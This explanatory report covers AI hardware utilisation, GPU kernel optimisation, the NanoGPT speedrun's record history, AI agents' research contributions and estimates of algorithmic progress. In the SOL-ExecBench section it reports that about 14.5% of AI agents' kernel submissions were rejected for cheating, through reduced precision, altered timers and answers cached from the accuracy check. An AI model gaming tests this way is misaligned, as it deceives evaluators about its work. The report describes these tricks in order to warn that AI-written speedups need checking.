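When the run was going smoothly, its MFU was 21% of the 16-bit peak. Slow periods after restarts brought the average down to 18%. Only 77% of total time went into training steps that contributed to the finished model, a share that Reflection AI calls goodput. Multiplying 18% by 77% shows that the run put about 14% of the chips' possible arithmetic to use.

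The run recovered from 103 interruptions. Causes included power faults, failed network cards and login credentials that expired mid-run. Training typically resumed within 10 minutes, but MFU took another 50 minutes to return to 95% of its normal level, and in 19 cases the run crashed again before MFU reached that level. The team held its fixes for a planned relaunch, which raised goodput from 73.2% to 92.3% for the last fifth of the steps.

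Removing every interruption and slow restart would have made Beam's run about 1.5 times as fast. Raising its steady MFU from 21% to the 34% that DeepSeek-V3 reached in Nvidia's 16-bit benchmark would have sped it up by another factor of 1.6. Together, these changes would have made the run about 2.5 times as fast, and engineers have shown that results at least close to each are possible. It is much less certain that they can achieve the remaining factor of about three, from 34% to 100%.

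Beam's MFU was lower still in later training on longer texts, at 13.7% for 32,000 tokens and 7.7% for 512,000. Part of this fall may come from Reflection AI leaving the arithmetic in attention out of its count. That arithmetic was only about 2% of the total in the main run but should take up a larger share on long texts.

The lowest figure for a leading developer is an MFU of around 11% at xAI, which has about 500,000 GPUs. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports the figure from an internal company memo. A researcher at a rival firm called it "appallingly low" but said that most competitors struggle to pass 40%. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives 43% for Meta and 46% for Google, and says that xAI is aiming for 50%.

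These company figures may not be comparable with those for single runs. The Information reports that researchers use chips in bursts and then leave them idle while they study the results. If xAI's average includes this idle time, better scheduling could raise the average without making any training program faster.

### What fills the rest of the time

A chip comes near its peak speed only when its matrix units are busy. Hazy Research (2024), a Stanford group that writes GPU software, says the H100 can do about 60 trillion FLOP/s of work other than matrix multiplication, so it reaches at most about 6% of its peak when those units are idle.

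They are idle more often in mixture-of-experts models. Nvidia found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the time in Llama-3 405B, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token), but less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3. The experts' matrices are small, so multiplying them also often leaves part of the chip unused. Sorting tokens by expert and putting them back in order adds about 9% to a layer's time, even after optimisation.

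Communication can take even longer. The experts are spread across many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. In DeepSeek-V3, this can take up to 60% of training time if engineers do nothing about it. Dense models have less communication overhead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts it at 10–15% on 64 GPUs for one common way of dividing up the model.

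Chips also wait for each other. Developers often put a model's first layers on one group of chips, the next layers on another, and so on. The later groups are idle at the start of a batch, and the earlier ones at the end. With four groups, the guide estimates that this wastes 15–25% of the time. It also warns that assigning a job to scattered machines in a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower, because the network becomes congested.

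Software can hide much of the communication by running it at the same time as arithmetic. Nvidia did this on H100s, where sending tokens between servers would otherwise have taken nearly half of each training step. In a GB200 rack, fast links join all 72 chips, so the exchange took little time to begin with. The bottleneck moved to the CPUs, which could not launch kernels on the GPUs fast enough. Nvidia then recorded sequences of kernels that the GPU can run from a single command.

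As with attention kernels, each improvement made the next bottleneck matter more. Switching DeepSeek-V3 from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on a GB200 doubled the peak arithmetic rate but made training only 22% faster. By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of about 36% of the work would give the same speedup.

Engineers can still make large gains on systems they have not yet tuned. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) sped up training by as much as 1.71 times on Aurora, a supercomputer with Intel chips, by writing special kernels for the experts and reorganising how the chips update parameters. When they used 32 times as many processors, they kept about 90% of the ideal speedup, so communication between processors does not have to cancel out the benefit of a larger cluster.

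Some MFU is lost to design choices that make training faster and cheaper overall. For example, a mixture-of-experts model that needed a fifth of the arithmetic of an equally good dense model but ran at half its MFU would still train 2.5 times as fast. Nvidia says that recent mixture-of-experts models cost about a tenth as much to train as dense models of the same quality.

The opposite mistake is to minimise arithmetic and ignore MFU. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares real training runs of several mixture-of-experts configurations. One configuration learned more per FLOP than another but kept the chips less busy. The second got about 1.2 times as much model computation from the same hardware, and later in training it had learned more for the same amount of hardware time.

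MFU can be far lower in other kinds of AI. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured 1.43% for a video recommendation model in a small test on six GPUs. Such models spend much of their time looking up stored information and do comparatively little matrix multiplication.

### A 23% faster kernel and a 1% shorter run

In 2025, Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, its AI system for improving programs, on a matrix multiplication kernel used to train its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices into blocks. This made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

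Amdahl's law explains the difference. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 18.7% of its own running time. If this shortened the whole run by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3% of the run's time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the kernel instantaneous, training time would have fallen by only about 5.3%.

A 1% saving is valuable on a run that costs many millions of dollars, but it takes many such improvements to make a system much faster. Nvidia's figures imply that even if matrix multiplication took no time at all, the dense Llama model would train only about 3.3 times as fast and DeepSeek-V3 less than twice as fast.

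### How far kernels are from their limits

Fu also thinks that AI can do much of this work. In a January 2026 debate with Dettmers, described in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he said that AI agents had already crossed a threshold in writing GPU kernels. Nvidia's SOL-ExecBench, released in March 2026, tests how close such agents' kernels come to the speed-of-light bound.

Lin and colleagues began with 124 AI models that generate or process text, images, sound or video. They used a language model to pick out 7,400 pieces of these models' calculations, then narrowed them to the benchmark's 235 problems. Some problems are single operations, and others combine several.

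If T is the kernel's running time, B the baseline's and L the speed-of-light limit, the score is

1 / (1 + (T − L) / (B − L))

With a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 70 scores 1 / (1 + 20/50), or 0.71.

The agents' median score of 0.732, measured against ordinary PyTorch code, means that the typical kernel had closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the limit, not that it ran at 73% of the maximum speed. How close a kernel with this score comes to the limit depends on how slow the PyTorch version was. The kernel would take 1.7 times as long as the limit if PyTorch took three times as long, and almost 12 times as long if PyTorch took 30 times as long.

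The median score was lowest for single operations (0.688) and highest for a set of standard operations used to serve language models (0.789). The agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, so engineers writing lower-level code might get closer to the limits.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether a large speedup means a kernel is near its limit. They found a correlation of only 0.10 between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its remaining distance from the limit. Some kernels ran ten times as fast as PyTorch but took more than ten times as long as the limit.

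As with the Python matrix multiplication, the size of a speedup depends heavily on how slow the original code was. If a program takes 100 times as long as its limit and an engineer makes it ten times faster, it could still become another ten times faster. A program that takes only 1.5 times as long as its limit can never become more than 50% faster. There is therefore little reason to conclude from a series of large speedups that the gains are running out, or from a series of small ones that much remains.

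Speedups are some guide to the work already done, as they had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of the original gap that a kernel had closed. For any single program with a known limit, a speedup of a given factor reduces the remaining distance by that factor. Comparing speedups is misleading when the programs started at different distances from their limits.

Lin and colleagues rejected 589 of the agents' submissions (14.5%) for cheating. The most common trick was to compute with fewer bits than the problem allowed. Other agents altered the timer, or saved a correct answer during the accuracy check and returned it during the timed runs. Reported speedups from AI-written kernels therefore need careful checking, especially where nobody has calculated a limit that would expose an impossible result.

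### Low MFU when a model generates text

The single-digit MFU that Fu mentions for serving models is weaker evidence of waste, because generating text is usually limited by memory bandwidth. A B200 needs to process about 280 tokens at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy, and mixture-of-experts models make that even harder to achieve.

DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. If 512 users are each waiting for their next token, an average expert receives 512 × 8/256, or 16 tokens. Arithmetic becomes the limit at about 280 tokens per expert, which would take almost 9,000 users at once. With 16 tokens, the experts' multiplications can use at most about 6% of the chips' peak speed, even if the chips read from memory constantly. Rewriting the kernels could not change this, because the chips would still have to read the same parameters for the same few tokens.

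Changing how the system divides work among its chips can help. In a small system, each chip holds many experts and must read them all for a limited number of users. If engineers spread the experts across more chips and combine the users' requests, each chip reads fewer parameters and uses each one for more tokens. This works best when fast links connect many chips, as in a rack of 72, and when there are enough users to keep them all busy. Dettmers similarly argues that small operators cannot match the efficiency of large AI companies with current software. He thinks better software could fix this, which seems to conflict with his view that little is left to gain in serving models.

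Another method, multi-token prediction, uses the idle arithmetic units to save time. A small extra component predicts several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them all in one pass, reading its parameters only once. If three tokens are right, the user gets three in little more than the time of one. When a system is serving so many users that arithmetic is the limit, checking wrong predictions takes time away from useful work, and the method can make the service slower.

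### Serving DeepSeek V4, from day 0 to day 43

When a developer releases a model with a new design, the software for running it is usually unfinished. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici, Chen and four others, SemiAnalysis, 2026) records how quickly engineers improved that software for DeepSeek's V4 Pro after its release in April 2026. The model and the chips stayed the same, so the record comes close to measuring software gains alone.

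On B200 GPUs, the serving program vLLM produced 300,000 tokens per second for each megawatt of power on day 0, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second. By 5 June it produced nearly 500,000, about 1.7 times as many. Each GPU accounts for 2.17 kilowatts, including the data centre's overheads, so each went from serving about 13 users at that speed to almost 22.

Shan and colleagues call this a pure software gain. The improvements included spreading experts across more chips, improving scheduling, and adding new kernels for 4-bit numbers. Part of the gain may therefore have come from making fuller use of the chip's faster number formats. On the B300, a kernel that handles all the experts together and a change in how the chips shared the work tripled output in less than a week.

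The largest gain was on AMD's MI355X. On day 0 the model ran on it at only one or two tokens per second for each user, which is slower than most people read, because much of the model was running on slow, general-purpose PyTorch code that AMD's engineers had not yet replaced. By day 26 total output had risen more than a hundredfold. The engineers had also moved the experts from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, so the day 0 and day 26 results used different number formats. The MI355X still remained behind Nvidia's best systems.

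A 100-fold gain on one chip and a 1.7-fold gain on another therefore reflect how good the software was on release day more than how much each could still improve. Most of AMD's early gains came from replacing the slowest code and getting the 4-bit experts to work. The B200's software already worked well, so its engineers had fewer obvious faults to fix.

These gains cannot continue at this pace for long. If B200 output kept rising 1.7-fold every six weeks, it would grow more than 70-fold in a year. Shan and colleagues do not calculate a speed-of-light bound for V4 on the B200, so it is unclear from their record how much of the possible gain came in the first 43 days.

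Dettmers describes efficient serving as a largely solved engineering problem that needs careful work but little creativity. Much of the V4 record fits that description, since engineers were mostly adapting known techniques to a new model. But DeepSeek also released a new kernel with V4 that divides the experts into groups and lets some groups compute while others exchange data. In theory, it could run the expert layers of the smaller V4 model up to 1.92 times as fast as a simple version. An improvement that large suggests the problem was less solved at the end of 2025 than Dettmers thought.

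## The NanoGPT speedrun: one training program made faster again and again

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Entrants publish the code for each record, so anyone can see what changed, how much time it saved, and whether the change made better use of the chips or reduced the amount of arithmetic.

The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) require training to bring the model's loss on a fixed set of web text down to 3.28, which means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 27. The target comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose program reached it in 45 minutes in May 2024 while reproducing GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. Entrants can change the model, the training method and the code, but not the text. Results vary from run to run, so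 entrants usually have to show that their average loss over repeated runs meets the target.

### From 45 minutes to 77.5 seconds

The times below up to record 41 come from the project's log, *Modded-NanoGPT*. The last three come from *Aster* (2026), djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), and a talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026).

| Record | Date | Seconds | Main change | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
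| 1 | May 2024 | 2,700 | Karpathy's program | |
| 2 | June 2024 | 1,884 | Tuned learning rate, new position encoding | 30% |
| 3 | October 2024 | 1,494 | Muon optimiser | 21% |
| 5 | October 2024 | 912 | Several changes to the model's design | 32% |
| 9 | November 2024 | 492 | Extra connections between layers | 24% |
| 12 | November 2024 | 302 | FlexAttention | 30% |
| 19 | January 2025 | 189 | 8-bit output layer and other changes | 8% |
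| 21 | January 2025 | 176 | Smaller batches | 2% |
| 29 | September 2025 | 164 | FlashAttention-3 and other changes | 3% |
| 41 | October 2025 | 141 | NorMuon optimiser | 0.6% |
| 69 | Early 2026 | 95.2 | Kernels rewritten by the AI agent Aster | 1.7% |
| 82 | May 2026 | 81.2 | Small correction to attention | 0.7% |
| After 83 | June 2026 | 77.5 | Changes found by Recursive's AI system | 2.8% |

(The last column compares each record with the one just before it. Wang (2026) gives the June time as 77.34 seconds.)

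The program became 35 times faster in just over two years.

### Large gains, then small but steady ones

Grouping the records shows how the pace changed:

| Records | Period | Seconds | Average saving per record | Time to halve at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | May to November 2024 | 2,700 to 302 | 18% | 2 months |
| 12 to 21 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 302 to 176 | 6% | 3 months |
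| 21 to 41 | January to October 2025 | 181 to 141 | 1.2% | 2 years |
| 41 to 78 | October 2025 to March 2026 | 141 to 86 | 1.3% | 7 months |
| 78 to 83 | March to June 2026 | 86 to 80 | 1.4% | 2 years |

(Record 21 took 181 seconds when the organisers timed it again under new rules and with newer software.)

A plot of the logarithm of the training time against the number of records falls steeply for the first dozen records, bends, and is almost straight for the last sixty. Returns clearly diminished during the first twenty records. Since then, each record has cut the time by about the same percentage, which amounts to fewer seconds as the time gets shorter. The percentages should also shrink as the program nears its minimum possible time, but they have not done so far.

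The same line is much more uneven when plotted against date. It was nearly flat from late January to late May 2025, and a forecaster who fitted an S-curve then might have predicted that the time would level off at about three minutes. Over the next year, the time fell by more than half. Most of the difference in pace between 2025 and early 2026 came from the number of records, which rose from 20 in the nine months to October 2025 to 37 in the next five months.

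Returns could still be diminishing despite a steady gain per record if each record took more work than the last. To check this, METR (2026) interviewed two of the most active contributors in July and asked a language model to judge the effort behind each record. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, per 1% improvement, with no clear rise since January 2025. METR found this stability surprising and calls the estimates highly uncertain. At that rate, halving the training time takes about 69 successive 1% improvements, 1,100 hours and $170,000. Most of those hours go into ideas that fail, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

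Djdumpling and two classmates at Yale, who set the record of May 2026, tried a couple of dozen ideas before one worked. Attention's output for each token partly repeats information the model already has about that token. The team let each attention head learn how much of this repetition to remove, which let them cut training from 1,440 scheduled steps to 1,410. In tests on H200 chips, the shorter schedule saved 1.64 seconds, but the new operations added 1.09 seconds, for a net saving of 0.55 seconds.

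That change took about 15 lines of code and gained 0.7%. Record 18, in January 2025, saved 5% by changing one setting from 30 to 15. The gain per line has therefore shrunk in at least some cases, but lines of code are a poor measure of effort, since the Yale team's 15 lines don't include everything it tried and dropped.

The failures also show how well tuned the program had become. When djdumpling let the model learn how sharply each attention head should focus, every head returned to roughly the existing setting within 200 steps. Starting with shorter texts should have saved about three seconds, but the program had to recompile its code each time the length changed, which took longer than the time saved. Djdumpling concludes that adding something small is easier than replacing a part that others have tuned for months.

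### A floor that moved

For any one version of the program, we can estimate a floor by dividing the arithmetic it needs by the chips' peak speed. Karpathy's run used 10 billion tokens. With six FLOP per parameter per token, and leaving aside attention, that comes to

6 × 124 million × 10 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP

Eight H100s can perform at most 8 × 989 trillion, or 7.9 × 10^15, FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Code running at that rate would have taken 940 seconds, or nearly 16 minutes. Less than five months later, record 5 took 15.2 minutes.

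Entrants had found ways to reach the same loss with less text. By early 2025, Jordan put the requirement at 0.73 billion tokens, which lowers the arithmetic to 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP and the minimum time at the chips' peak speed to 69 seconds. The run actually took about 181 seconds, so it used 38% of that peak, barely more than the 35% that Karpathy's had used. Arithmetic had fallen almost 14-fold, while better execution had made the run only about 1.1 times faster.

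*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay that uses AI models to help estimate the arithmetic behind each record, also attributes a factor of about 1.1 to everything except arithmetic over the whole contest up to 2026. It notes that Karpathy's program already had fast kernels, so there was less to gain from execution than there would have been in 2019.

If the June 2026 program also uses 38% of the peak, better execution could make it at most 2.6 times as fast in 16 bits, bringing its time down to about 30 seconds. The minimum would be about 15 seconds if every multiplication could use 8-bit numbers. A method that needs less arithmetic would lower both minimums. According to the essay, the arithmetic and text needed could fall by several more orders of magnitude, especially if entrants could make larger changes to the design, but this is a guess.

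### Muon

The contest's best-known product is Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters). The usual optimiser, Adam, sets the step size separately for each parameter, whereas Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters at once. The proposed change to a matrix is usually much stronger in some directions than in others, and Muon makes the strengths roughly equal so that the model also learns from the weaker directions.

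Finding the directions exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down so that no strength exceeds 1, then applies a formula five times that needs only matrix multiplication. Its effect on a strength x is

x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Strengths of 0.9 and 0.1, a ninefold difference, become about 0.68 and 0.71. The results don't settle at exactly 1, but Jordan found this hardly matters. He reports that Muon needs about a third less training text than Adam in this contest, uses less memory, and adds under 2% to the running time.

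After Muon has evened out the directions, NorMuon, the optimiser behind record 41, also divides each row of the matrix by that row's recent typical size, as explained by varunneal, who set several of the records.

### Which kinds of gain ran out

Many records combine several changes, so any sorting is rough. These are large early records and later ones of each kind:

| Kind of change | Early record | Later record |
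|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 21% (Muon, October 2024) | 0.6% (NorMuon, October 2025) |
| Architecture | 32% (several changes, October 2024) | about 5% (token-pair table, January 2026) |
| Number format | 5% (16-bit intermediate results, November 2024) | 0.5% (16-bit loss calculation, September 2025) |
| Kernels and libraries | 30% (FlexAttention, November 2024) | 1.7% (Aster, early 2026) |
| Data handling | 1% (batches that start with a new document, July 2025) | 2% (loading data in the background, September 2025) |

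Gains from changing number formats seem to have run out first. They were always small, because Karpathy's program already did most of its arithmetic in 16 bits and H100s have no 4-bit arithmetic. Changes to data handling have also brought only small gains, but the rules forbid the most promising change, choosing better text.

Changes to the model's architecture have kept producing gains the longest. In January 2026, ClassicLarry saved 5.6 seconds, one of the largest percentage gains in a year, mostly by giving the model a table of learned numbers for pairs of neighbouring tokens (*New Record*, 2026). *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 improvements from mid-2025 and attributes about 19 seconds of the savings to machine-learning changes and 9 to engineering.

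Gains from better optimisers are less exhausted than the optimiser row suggests. A separate track of the contest fixes the model and the data, lets entrants change little except the optimiser and its settings, and counts training steps instead of seconds. The human record on that track fell 13% between May and August 2026, from 2,990 steps to 2,600. Some of the methods used may be too slow per step to help in the main contest.

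Ready-made ideas also became scarcer. In April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by origin. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0-fold, and new inventions for 1.6-fold. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later ones were inventions. Much of the rapid early progress therefore came from updating an old design. The contest's gain in arithmetic efficiency averages only about 1.6-fold a year over the seven years since GPT-2 appeared, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*.

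### What AI agents have added

In 2025, AI agents could not reliably reproduce speedrun improvements that people had already made. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 19 tasks, each of which provided the code for one record and required the agent to reproduce the next. The agents struggled even when hints described the improvement in detail.

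Between September 2025 and early 2026, four records credited both an AI agent and a human. The first three saved between 0.9% and 1.7% each. The fourth agent, Station, also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but found them similar to recent human ones. Nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded the four records.

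METR then ran six agents itself, starting from record 78, and compared their results with its estimate of what people achieve for the same money. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but no agent stayed ahead of human work once the budget passed about $3,000. At $2,500 per 1%, that budget buys a gain of 1.2%. METR's set-up wasted money on experiments, but METR thinks a less wasteful one would not have raised the agents' best scores much.

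In June 2026, a system built by the AI company Recursive did better, with a 2.8% gain that was about twice the recent average for a record. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes how the system proposes an idea, tests it, and uses the result to choose its next experiment.

Agents have come closest to the best human results on the optimiser track. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Code and Codex made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, and Claude reached 2,930 steps against the human record of 2,990. The agents got their results by combining and tuning methods that people had published, some of them during those two weeks. When the researchers accepted only new ideas, neither agent beat the baseline.

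In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The runs started from 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, reached 3,010 after a day and 2,726 after almost nine. It saved about as many steps in the first day as in the rest of the run. Most models found similar ideas, and none produced a fundamentally new method. The better models were more careful about telling small gains from random variation.

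### Do the gains carry over to larger models?

Of the contest's ideas, Muon has transferred best to other models. METR reports that the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it. Karpathy has also moved many of the contest's ideas into nanochat, his program for training small chatbots. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he says nanochat can now train a model that beats the original 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 in about three hours of training, for $73.

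Several tests suggest that the gains shrink as models get larger. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 program to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the larger GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 using Karpathy's code. This cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, when the small model was training 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as at the start. The contest also has a track for a 350-million-parameter model. Its first record, set in January 2025 with a scaled-up version of the small program, was 12 times as fast as Karpathy's version, while the small program had reached a 15-fold speedup.

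Both comparisons combine the effects of many changes. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) isolates the optimiser and tunes each one carefully, since comparison with a badly tuned optimiser makes a new one look better than it is. The best optimisers of Muon's type trained models with 100 million parameters about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, a standard version of Adam, but only about 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

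Differences between versions of Muon may shrink too. *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) compares four versions at three sizes:

| Optimiser | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 3.1980 | 3.0255 | 2.7859 |
| Muon-Nesterov | 3.1996 | 3.0195 | 2.7830 |
| MONA | 3.2210 | 3.0316 | 2.7824 |
| AIMuon | 3.1945 | 3.0187 | 2.7819 |

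The gap between the best and worst final loss fell from 0.027 to 0.013 and then 0.004 as the models got larger. MONA, the worst version on the two smaller models, came second on the largest. This is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the larger models also trained on more text, the designs and data differed, and the two larger models had only one run per optimiser. AIMuon's lead over plain Muon also did not shrink steadily.

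A gain that shrinks between 100 million and 1.2 billion parameters could vanish in models hundreds of times larger, or level off at a small but valuable amount. The contest also cannot reveal improvements whose benefit grows with scale, because a method that helps only large models would never set a record.

### What the stopwatch leaves out

The rules reward some things that a developer of large models would not want. The timing excludes the roughly seven minutes the program spends compiling on its first run, which is more than five times as long as the June 2026 training run. Looking up parameters in a table takes little time, so entrants have added large tables of them, which take up memory. Two record-setting entries in September 2025 let the model use a longer stretch of preceding text in the final test than in training, which lowers the measured loss without improving what the model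 has learned.

The target encourages overfitting, because entrants have tuned dozens of settings against the same loss on the same text and stop as soon as they reach it. Djdumpling found that optimisers which keep long-running averages had no time to warm up in a run of about 1,500 steps, though they might well help in a longer one. The margins are also very small. Later tests showed that records 22 to 25 had probably finished at a loss of 3.281, just above the target. *Modded-NanoGPT* keeps them because the likely cause was the organiser's change to how the output layer rounds numbers to 8 bits.

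## Training efficiency: from the LSTM to the modern Transformer

The NanoGPT speedrun covers two years of work on one small model. Across the field, estimates of software progress range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, and this progress has no known limit.

### Early estimates for images and text

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI trained image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 until each was as accurate as AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom. This meant including the right label among five guesses for 79.1% of the test pictures. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less arithmetic than AlexNet, MobileNet 11 times less, two versions of ShuffleNet 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet, from 2019, 44 times less. The arithmetic needed halved about every 16 months, an efficiency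 gain of roughly 1.7-fold a year.

That figure depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It went through the training images 90 times, but its accuracy had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown thought their method missed a lot of progress, because it leaves out the advances that first made the target accuracy reachable.

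For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues relied mostly on published results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses the size, training data and loss of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss and multiplied its two inputs, parameters (N) and training tokens (D), by factors that grow with a model's release date:

effective N = N × e^(a × years), effective D = D × e^(b × years)

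The best-fitting values of a and b imply that the computing needed to reach a given loss fell 2.7-fold each year. That is a halving time of 8.4 months, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 months to 14.3. Extended over 2014 to 2023, this trend gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, though Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between two models in their data. Over the same years, the actual computing used for training grew about a million-fold.

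Their formula assumes steady exponential progress, so a good fit can't rule out an S-curve. They also tested whether the pace changed after various dates and found no sign of a slowdown.

### Why the yearly estimates differ so much

Epoch AI's 2026 review, the source of the best guess of tenfold a year, collects later estimates made from public data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on one scale before measuring progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures how quickly later models match an ability that an earlier model had reached. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) fitted another statistical model.

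| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

(MIRI's range is an 80% interval. The range for *Algorithmic progress in language models* comes from updated data.)

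The main problem is a shortage of data, because companies often keep their training compute secret and few tests stay useful for long. Some researchers choose a level of ability, find the handful of models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. This can give absurd results when the models were released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply a fivefold gain every month, or a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

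The choice of models also affects less extreme estimates. MIRI's headline figure of 60-fold is an average over several ability levels, and the median is 16-fold. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post argues that a few inefficient models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, account for most of the result. Their developers had used huge amounts of computing to make up for weaker methods, so later models could match them with much less.

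A trend line through four or five models may mostly reflect which models are on it, because individual models differ so much in efficiency. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, separating the effects of compute, release date and developer on MMLU-Pro scores. Methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Even after allowing for release date and developer, they found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, a gap equal to about three years of shared progress.

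Mertens and colleagues also found that better methods helped small models more than they helped the best models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. At the frontier, training compute rose about 5,000-fold and accounted for 80–90% of performance. An estimate of efficiency gains based on cheap imitations of older models will therefore be higher than one based on methods shared across the field.

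Statistical assumptions add further uncertainty. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. If companies with better methods also tend to use more computing, the effect of one can be wrongly attributed to the other. According to Whitfill, as cited in Epoch AI's review, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated. The review adds that all these studies account for post-training (such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models) poorly or not at all, and that developers sometimes tune models to do well on tests.

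### Removing improvements one at a time

An experiment can avoid some of these problems. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced components with older ones, one at a time, in a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | Older component | Saving in computing |
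|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer (keeps numbers in a steady range) | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU (a function applied between layers) | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm (a simpler normalisation) | Ordinary layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other schedules | under 1.05× |

The choice of optimiser mattered about as much as the placement of normalisation. Adam was 1.7 to 1.9 times as efficient as the method it replaced, even when that method was carefully tuned.

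When Gundlach and colleagues restored several old components at once, efficiency fell much less than the individual results implied. Multiplying the individual gains gave a predicted saving of about 3.5-fold, but the measured saving was 1.33-fold. They suggest that modern components work well together, so an old component does more harm in a modern model than it did in its original one. Studies that test one improvement at a time and multiply the results will therefore tend to overstate progress.

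They added estimates from other papers for changes they could not test, but the total was less than 100-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

### Two lines with different slopes

They found most of the rest by comparing the Transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM has no need of attention: it reads text one token at a time and carries what it has learned forward in a memory of fixed size. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the largest Transformer having 29 million parameters, and fitted a formula to the best loss each could reach with C FLOP of training:

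Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

On a chart with logarithmic scales, where computing increases to the right, the part of the loss above 1.9 follows a falling straight line for each design. The horizontal distance between the lines is the saving in computing. If the lines were parallel, the Transformer would save the same factor at every scale. But its line is steeper, because its exponent is larger, so the gap widens to the right. These figures follow from the two formulas:

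| Transformer's FLOP | Loss | FLOP an LSTM would need | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 5.37 | 6 × 10^15 | 6 |
| 10^17 | 4.16 | 4 × 10^18 | 37 |
| 10^19 | 3.37 | 2 × 10^21 | 220 |
| 10^21 | 2.86 | 1 × 10^24 | 1,300 |
| 10^23 | 2.53 | 8 × 10^26 | 7,900 |

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training computing multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The study reports a 6.3-fold advantage at about 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The switch to the Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its benefit grows with the computing used for training.

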